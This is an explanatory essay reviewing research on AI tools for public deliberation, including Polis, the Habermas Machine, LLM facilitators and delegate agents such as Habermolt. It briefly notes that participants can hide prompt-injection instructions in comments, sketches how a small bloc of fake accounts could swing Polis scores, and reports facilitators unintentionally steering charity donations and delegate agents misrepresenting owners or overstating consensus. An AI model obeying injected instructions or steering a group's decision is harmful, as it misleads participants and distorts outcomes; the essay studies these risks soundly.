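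An example in Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), a follow-up to *Generative Social Choice*, shows why balance matters. Nine people hold one opinion and a tenth holds the opposite. A list with one statement for each side would satisfy an older, weaker standard, because everyone finds a statement they like, but it would suggest that opinion is evenly divided. Balanced representation gives nine tenths of the space to the majority. The drawback, as *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) notes, is that a balanced list may contain several statements that say much the same thing.

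The guarantee is weaker than its name may suggest, because it ensures only that at least one member of a large enough group does well, not that all of them do. It also does not cover a minority of 15 per cent when the list has five statements, because each statement represents 20 per cent.

### Testing the lists

The guarantee assumes that a language model can write the best possible statement and predict how everyone would rate it. A later version of the paper by Fish and colleagues tests this with a survey on abortion from August 2024. One hundred Americans described their views and rated five sample statements on a seven-point scale. OpenAI's GPT-4o predicted ratings that the researchers had withheld, and was off by an average of 0.93 points.

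The procedure then produced five statements. Three favoured abortion rights, one opposed them, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but accepted it in cases of special hardship. The researchers showed these to another 100 Americans, along with five statements that GPT-4o had written from a single request to summarise the first group's views.

| | Procedure with the guarantee | Single request to GPT-4o |
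|---|---|---|
| People whose statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally" | 84 | 78 |
| Average rating (0 to 6) | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| Largest group that would all prefer the same statement from the other list, by the standard above | 5 | 9 |

Neither list showed a violation of the guarantee, because a violation would take a group of 20, but the test covered only the ten statements in the survey. The gain over a simple request was modest. Both sets of ratings are also inflated, because the researchers matched people to statements after seeing the ratings and chose the matching that gave the highest average.

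A national consultation would produce more text than a model can read at once. Fish and colleagues prove that if opinions can take any pattern, a model that reads only an eighth of the participants at a time may need exponentially many attempts. If opinions have some structure, such as positions along a few dimensions, random samples are enough, and the sample size does not depend on the size of the population. It grows with *k*⁴, where *k* is the number of statements, and for five statements *k*⁴ is 625.

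### What machine summaries leave out

*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* predicts that language models will replace the teams who would otherwise read and categorise contributions. It also warns that minority views are often underrepresented, both in the text models learn from and in the summaries they write.

Boehmer and colleagues' program, PROSE, limits the total length of the list instead of the number of statements, and its guarantee weakens gradually as the model makes more errors. They tested it on three sets of 80 patients' drug reviews and on comments by 41 people from an earlier Polis conversation in Bowling Green. For comparison, they gave GPT-4o all the comments and asked for a proportional summary.

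The plain summary did poorly on one set of reviews, in which favourable and unfavourable ratings were equally common. The researchers checked 100 other statements and found 65 for which it had neglected a group large enough to deserve space, compared with 19 for PROSE. The least satisfied quarter of patients rated their part of the plain summary at 2 or lower on a six-point scale, compared with 3 or lower for PROSE. The gap was smaller in Bowling Green, with 13 such statements for the plain summary and 5 for PROSE.

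These results support the worry about asking a model for a summary and trusting the answer. They are less reliable as a measure of how well PROSE represents people, because GPT-4o supplied the ratings rather than the patients or residents. The statements used as checks also came from PROSE's own drafts, from which it had already selected the best by its own criteria.

A randomised trial by Venkat (2024), cited by Gelauff, provides more direct evidence. People in a nationally representative sample felt better represented by a summary from a social-choice method than by one from Polis.

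Participants could also check the summary themselves. Fish and colleagues suggest that people vote on the machine's list alongside statements by other participants. Organisers would adopt the list only if no participant's statement revealed a neglected group. This would catch a missing opinion if somebody had written it down, but it would require another round of voting.

### Who turns up, and who can flood the system

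Even when a website is open to everyone, only some people take part. *Solving the Problem of “Many-to-One” Communicative Action* (Esterling, Treves and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who choose to attend public meetings are often older, white, male and affluent, and that online meetings tend to reproduce these inequalities. Organisers can draw a random sample instead, as Anthropic did, but then participation is no longer open to everyone.

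Polis's score partly protects against the effects of low turnout. If only half of the small group in the town had voted, with the same 70 per cent in favour of publishing the maps, the score would have fallen only from 0.47 to 0.46. But the score doesn't reflect the views of a group that stays away altogether, or of non-voters whose views differ from those of the voters in their group.

An organised campaign could exploit the same formula, because a small bloc that looks like a distinct group can veto a statement. Large numbers alone achieve little. If 1,000 new accounts join the large group and support the barrier, the barrier's total rises from 80 to 1,080, but its score rises only from 0.131 to 0.136 because the small group still opposes it. If instead just 20 new accounts support the barrier and oppose the maps, and the software places them in a third group, the maps' score falls to 0.02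 while the barrier's stays at about 0.13, so the barrier moves ahead.

Such an attack is technically easy where organisers do not require people to log in. Polis then recognises participants by a browser cookie, and someone who deletes it can vote again as a new person. Gelauff excluded two of 271 conversations over doubts about the integrity of their votes, though a careful attack might leave no trace. Platforms that use language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which a participant hides instructions to the model in a comment. Fish and colleagues acknowledge that their method still needs protection against this.

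### Does voting on statements count as deliberation?

Landemore holds that even a perfect machine summary of everyone's opinions would lack the exchange of reasons that makes laws legitimate. She considers such a summary a better kind of opinion poll and a possible starting point for deliberation. *Computing Consensus* (2026) makes a related point about Polis's developers, arguing that technologists who claim to save democracy also promote a particular idea of what democracy is.

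Records of how people use Polis support this objection. The median first visit lasts about four minutes and includes 28 votes, or one every eight or nine seconds, and fewer than one in ten participants return. People take about 10 per cent longer to vote when they disagree with the majority, which suggests that they hesitate briefly but hardly that they weigh arguments. A statement may contain a reason, and reading it may change someone's mind, but nobody can question the author. In Taiwan and Austria, people exchanged reasons in the workshop or assembly that received the results.

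Other platforms let people argue. *Reason against the machine?* (Shortall, Itten and colleagues, 2022), a review from Delft University of Technology, surveyed their design features. Ordinary forums are easy to use, but they sort posts by time instead of topic, so people repeat one another and lose track of the argument. Tools that display arguments as a map help participants clarify their thinking and connect information, but people may need training to use them. Moderators can greatly improve a discussion, but they can also introduce their own biases. One estimate in the review is that platforms need one moderator for every 20 users. Critics of automated moderation object that an algorithm cannot take part in giving and weighing reasons.

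Shortall and colleagues conclude that designers have focused on technical ways of handling more people and may have neglected what makes a discussion good. Most of the research tested platforms on a small and unusual segment of the world's population. Little of it examined how to accommodate differences of gender, culture, language or cognitive ability, which would be the first to arise on a platform open to a whole city or country.

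## Trials of language models as mediators and delegates

People who vote on statements in Polis cannot question the people who wrote them, and a summary written afterwards comes too late for participants to answer. Language models can also take part while a group is still deciding. A mediator model collects members' opinions and drafts a text they might all accept. A facilitator model joins a live chat and writes its own messages, whereas the automated moderator in deliberative polls mainly manages a speaking queue. A delegate model takes part in a person's place.

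### The Habermas Machine

The best-known mediator is the Habermas Machine, built at Google DeepMind and named after Habermas's idea that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Most worked in groups of five, but the members never spoke to each other. They spent about 15 minutes on each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

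1. Each member privately writes an opinion, 65 words long on average and usually with a reason.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model, trained on earlier participants' ratings, predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects a few drafts to show the group.
5. The members rank these drafts themselves, and each writes a critique of the winner.
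6. The program writes new versions that take the critiques into account. The members rank these too, then choose between the old winner and the new one.

The voting rule is the Schulze method, which compares the drafts two at a time. If one draft beats every other (a Condorcet winner), it wins. If the majorities form a cycle, the method compares the strongest chains of victories between drafts. A compromise can therefore win even if only one of five members ranks it first. For example, if two members prefer a high flood barrier, two prefer none, and all four rank a low barrier second, the fifth member's first choice of a low barrier wins. The method also prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, which matters when one model writes them all. When Tessler and colleagues tested the system with parts removed, they found that this simulated election contributed most to the members'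 approval.

In 75 groups, a sixth member acted as mediator, with some training and a bonus promised for each statement the group liked best. Members preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the human's 44 per cent. The machine's statements were about 20 words longer on average, but members still endorsed them more strongly after a correction for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view. The human mediators were ordinary participants, so an experienced professional might have done better.

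Members preferred the statement revised after their critiques to the first one 64 to 68 per cent of the time. In a further experiment, they also preferred revisions based on their critiques to revisions written without them, so the effort of writing a critique does not fully explain this preference. An analysis of the texts suggests that minorities gained most from the revisions. These minorities made up 29 per cent of a group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29 per cent in the first statements and 36 per cent in the revised ones.

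### What the rise in agreement means

Tessler and colleagues measured a group's agreement as the gap between the shares of members on each side of a question. A group of five split four to one scores 80 − 20 = 60 points. In the main experiments, with 1,692 people, agreement rose by about eight points on average. One person switching to the majority in a group of five adds 40 points, so a rise of eight is equivalent to one such switch in every five discussions. In the first of these experiments, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23 to 39 per cent.

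Agreement did not change in 75 groups whose members read and rated each other's opinions instead of group statements. This is good evidence that mediation contributed to convergence, but not that the mediator had to be a machine. In an exploratory analysis, groups converged similarly when the human mediator's statement won.

The researchers also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people, whom the Sortition Foundation recruited to match the British population in age, gender, ethnicity, social position and region. It met for three one-hour sessions in April and May 2023 and discussed nine questions, without the experts or evidence that a citizens' assembly normally has. Agreement rose by a similar amount. Support rose from 60 to 75 per cent for reducing the number of prisoners, and from 39 to 51 per cent for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country. Opinions on Brexit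 did not change. The assembly had no control group, because all 200 participants used the machine.

The Habermas Machine ran on Chinchilla, a language model from 2022. In 2024 it outperformed Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model that was given only written instructions, because Tessler and colleagues had trained theirs on people's preferences. Both models are now out of date. A system built on a current model would probably write better statements, but how much people change their minds after reading them also depends on the people.

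Group size is a more important gap in the evidence, since the machine never mediated for more than five people in these experiments. In *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, some of the same researchers propose a way to include more. A thousand residents would form 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among the tables in each cluster of ten, and finally among the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every level, which they could not do if a model read all 1,000 opinions at once. The researchers worry that simply asking a model to please a large group would produce short, bland statements, but mediating in several levels could do the same. If one person at each table objects to a plan and the table's statement leaves that out, 100 people's objections disappear in the first round.

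### Does a facilitator help a group decide correctly?

How much people like a statement measures their preference, and a narrower gap between their views measures agreement, but neither can show that a group has made a better decision. The Habermas Machine does not check facts, so if five residents all underestimate the tide, it can help them agree on a barrier that is too low. The researchers also did not ask people outside a group whether they would accept its statement as a decision.

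Two experiments have tested language models as facilitators on problems with a right answer. Both used a hidden profile task, in which every group member knows some facts, only one member knows each of the others, and the best option is clear only when members pool what they know.

In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 281 groups of five to choose a city for a sporting event. Each member's facts favoured one city, but the group's combined facts favoured another. Groups had no help, a single reminder to share information, a human facilitator, or OpenAI's GPT-4o as facilitator, which posted a message every 90 seconds. GPT-4o led groups to share more information, mainly because the least active members contributed more. Neither kind of facilitator significantly affected the final choice.

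The second experiment had a better result. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to pick the best of three job candidates. Whenever somebody posted a message, GPT-5 scored how useful it would be to summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member, or argue for another candidate. It intervened only if a score exceeded 70 out of 100, and it had not been told which candidate was best. Of the 46 groups without GPT-5, 15 (33 per cent) agreed on the right candidate. This rose to 26 of 46 (57 per cent) both when GPT-5 wrote to the whole group and when it wrote privately to each member.

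This is the best evidence so far that a language model can improve a human group's decision, but it may overstate the improvement. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the right candidate, and facilitated groups were much more likely to be unanimous. Some of the gain could therefore come from persuading a last dissenter in groups where two people already favored the right candidate. The researchers also excluded 48 groups, mostly because a member never cast a final vote, which could bias the comparison if the facilitator affected who dropped out.

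The facilitated groups succeeded without sharing all their facts. Between them, the members of each group held six private facts about the best candidate. Groups without a facilitator mentioned 1.7 of these on average, and groups with a shared facilitator mentioned 2.3. Groups with private facilitators mentioned 1.9, an increase that could be due to chance, but they chose correctly as often as groups with a shared facilitator.

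The two experiments differed in the model, the size of the groups and the timing of the messages, so it is hard to say why only one found an effect. A likely reason is that the starting positions also differed. In the second task, each member's facts pointed to a different candidate, so members had to share their information. In the first, everyone began with the same wrong favourite, an error that is harder to discover and is familiar in politics.

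### Dividing money among charities

The closest test for questions of preference is *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with real money. Groups of three discussed how to divide donations among nine charities, with $7,200 at stake in total. Each group did three rounds, with three charities in each. In each round, members privately proposed a split, talked by text for five minutes, and then proposed again. The closer a group's final proposals were to one another, the more weight they had in the payout.

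The first study, with 204 people, compared facilitators based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini. The second, with 675 people, used only Gemini. Every group had one round without a facilitator, one with a facilitator that summarised, and one with a facilitator that asked questions when it detected problems such as people agreeing without giving reasons. The table shows the results of the second study.

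| | No facilitator | Summaries | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages from the three people | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Words from the facilitator | 0 | 186 | 120 |
| Inequality in messages sent (variance) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| "I felt heard" (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Global Fund for Women's share, compared with no facilitator | – | −3.8 points | −5.5 points |

Facilitation did not significantly increase agreement. It had little room to do so, because groups already agreed closely after talking on their own, and the payout rule gave them a reason to agree. Participation was no more equal with a facilitator, but people preferred the facilitated rounds, and nearly 200 comments praised the facilitators for including everyone. Parisi and colleagues call this an illusion of inclusion. Some facilitators also took up much of the conversation. In the first study, GPT-5 mini wrote 579 words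 in an average five-minute discussion, while the three people together wrote about 100.

The facilitators did change where some of the money went. A loss of 5.5 percentage points is $55 from every $1,000 that a group divides. The transcripts suggest that this was an unintended effect of the model's summaries. When the model repeated one member's unusual proposal, the numbers became a reference point for everyone. The study was not designed to look for such shifts, and most charities' shares changed less, so the finding needs a direct test. Measuring only agreement could miss this kind of influence, because three people can agree equally closely on two different ways to spend the same money.

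### Agents that deliberate for their owners

A language model can take over the mediator's work, but participants still have to write, read and rank. A delegate could do that for them too, if it represents them well. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) consider an agent a good representative if the process leads to an outcome of equal value to the participants, even if the agent doesn't write what its owner would have written. They report that training models to do this is feasible, using data from the Habermas Machine.

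The definition sensibly ignores differences of style, but it is very easy to satisfy in a large population. One participant in a million rarely changes the outcome, so an agent that argued the opposite of its owner's view would still satisfy it. Such errors would matter if thousands of agents made the same one, so an agent also has to match its owner's opinions.

Some evidence suggests that a language model can predict people's policy choices better than their political leaning alone. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, volunteers chose between pairs of policies taken from the two main candidates' programmes. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, trained six language models on some of these choices and used them to predict the rest. The models were more accurate than a rule that people on the left always choose Lula's proposals and people on the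 right always choose Bolsonaro's. All six are now obsolete, so current models may do better. But predicting which policy someone would pick today does not show what they would think after hearing the other side.

### Habermolt

Habermolt is a public website where people can send AI agents into discussions. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes how the site works and what happened after its launch. An agent first interviews its owner and keeps notes on the owner's views. At intervals that the owner sets, it looks through the open discussions and joins those where it judges that its notes are sufficient. It writes an opinion on the owner's behalf, ranks the statements proposed so far, and can add one of its own if an important position is missing. Owners can also send their agent to a particular discussion, in which case it first interviews them about that topic.

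The Schulze method picks the winning statement from the agents' rankings. Discussions have no rounds, so new statements can arrive at any time. The platform places each one in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents next review it, and recalculates the winner. Owners can edit anything their agent has written. A weekly email shows each owner the recent action by their agent that another model rates most likely to misrepresent them.

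By May 2026 the site's 159 agents had written 2,404 opinions in 140 discussions. Low and colleagues compared opinions within the same discussion on a scale where identical texts score 1. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those that followed an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with "Technical safety governance is". Agents with longer notes did not write more distinctive opinions, and opinions from agents that owners ran on other systems were just as similar.

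These figures suggest that the model's tendencies partly replaced the owners' views, but they are indirect evidence. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who sit through an interview probably have more definite views than those who let their agent choose. Nobody compared what the agents wrote with what their owners would have written. Researchers could test this by asking owners for their opinion before showing them the agent's.

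Few people used the safeguard against misrepresentation. Of the 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion through the site, only eight had ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied with the opinions, or may never have looked at them. When an owner corrects the notes, the change affects only what the agent does next, so earlier opinions based on the same mistake stay in place until the owner finds them.

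Low and colleagues also tested ten ways to produce a final statement, on ten discussions. The site's own method did best at writing statements that the agents would recognise as their view, but these were vague. Asking a model once for a specific statement produced the most practical proposals. The researchers conclude that reflecting the agents' views conflicts with making practical proposals, but their judges were language models that disagreed sharply. Agents preferred the specific statement to an ordinary summary 26 per cent of the time according to one judge and 87 per cent according to the other.

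If agents resemble one another more than their owners do, they will also agree too easily, and can report a consensus that their owners would not have reached. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, tested this with records of 100 human groups that had discussed a logic puzzle. Each agent started from one participant's original answer. In two follow-up analyses meant to make the comparison fairer, full consensus was 34 to 44 percentage points more common among the agents than among the people. Consensus among the agents also did not indicate that their answer was right. About a fifth of the people had never posted anything, whereas the agents almost always posted.

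### Agreement without an exchange of reasons

Critics doubt that any of this is deliberation. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) describes the Habermas Machine as a very controlled form of deliberation because participants cannot interact directly. They can criticise the group's statement but cannot ask another member to defend an opinion. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, summarises an objection by Volpe, who argues that Habermas never held that discussion should be organised to produce consensus, and that a program trained to maximise approval therefore has the wrong goal.

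The machine's developers reply that common ground need not be consensus. In linguistics, the term means whatever people accept for the purposes of a conversation, even if they do not believe it. A statement could therefore record that a group agrees on publishing the flood maps and disagrees about the barrier, which would give the group an agenda for its next meeting. The developers also point out that private writing protects people from social pressure, and that participants reported learning about other views.

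This is a good argument for using the machine to prepare for a discussion, but a weaker one for using it to replace the discussion. In the experiments, people moved closer together after reading mediated statements, although participants reported no change in their view on 60 per cent of occasions. The comparison with unmediated opinions cannot show whether those who moved were persuaded by a reason or found the wording agreeable. A trial could test this by giving some groups statements that include the members' reasons and other groups statements that give only the shared conclusion.

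The developers acknowledge that their method, in which people never meet, may do little to build trust or empathy, and that without these a policy everybody accepts in principle can fail in practice. *Computation and Deliberation*, a post on the website of Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human and relational side of deliberation. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI.

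### Who controls the wording

A mediator that writes every draft has an influence that no participant has. Tessler and colleagues tested for bias by checking whether groups moved towards a position more often when the machine's statements favoured it, and found no clear link. This makes large biases less likely, but the check covered only which side a statement favoured. The charity experiment suggests that a model can affect a decision just by choosing which proposals to repeat.

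Zaghouani suggests making each clause of a statement traceable to the comments that influenced it. To test whether a comment influenced a clause, the program would rewrite the statement without that comment and check whether the clause changed. Participants could challenge a clause that misrepresented them, and no statement would be final until people had approved it. This untested proposal would expose some of the mediator's choices, but it would be less useful for finding omitted arguments, because they leave no clause to trace.

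Participants can also try to steer the result. The Habermas Machine relies on people writing what they really think. Someone who uses it repeatedly could learn which exaggerations shift the group statement, and its developers say they cannot yet predict what strategic participants would do.

### What people lose by delegating

In *The Algorithmic Hand*, Peixoto (2025) sees deliberation partly as a way for citizens to learn about an issue and understand those who disagree with them. Peixoto complains that advocates of larger processes, including Tessler and colleagues, seldom explain what greater numbers are supposed to achieve. If the purpose is civic learning, a million agents talking to one another do not achieve it, because the citizens who were meant to learn do not take part.

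Low and colleagues accept that changing people's views through reasoned exchange is a central justification for deliberation, and they leave open whether Habermolt can do this. An agent's owner might learn something from reading the winning statement. But the platform cannot distinguish edits that correct an agent's mistake from edits that reflect a change of mind, and only eight people made revisions, which leaves little to study.

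The case for delegation is strongest for people who would otherwise not participate. Someone with no time to follow water policy may gain some influence when an agent speaks for them, and they lose no chance to learn. The case is weaker if a government treats the agents' activity as public participation and stops inviting people to meetings they would have attended. Those people would miss the discussion, and the government would have a record of their views that most of them had never checked.
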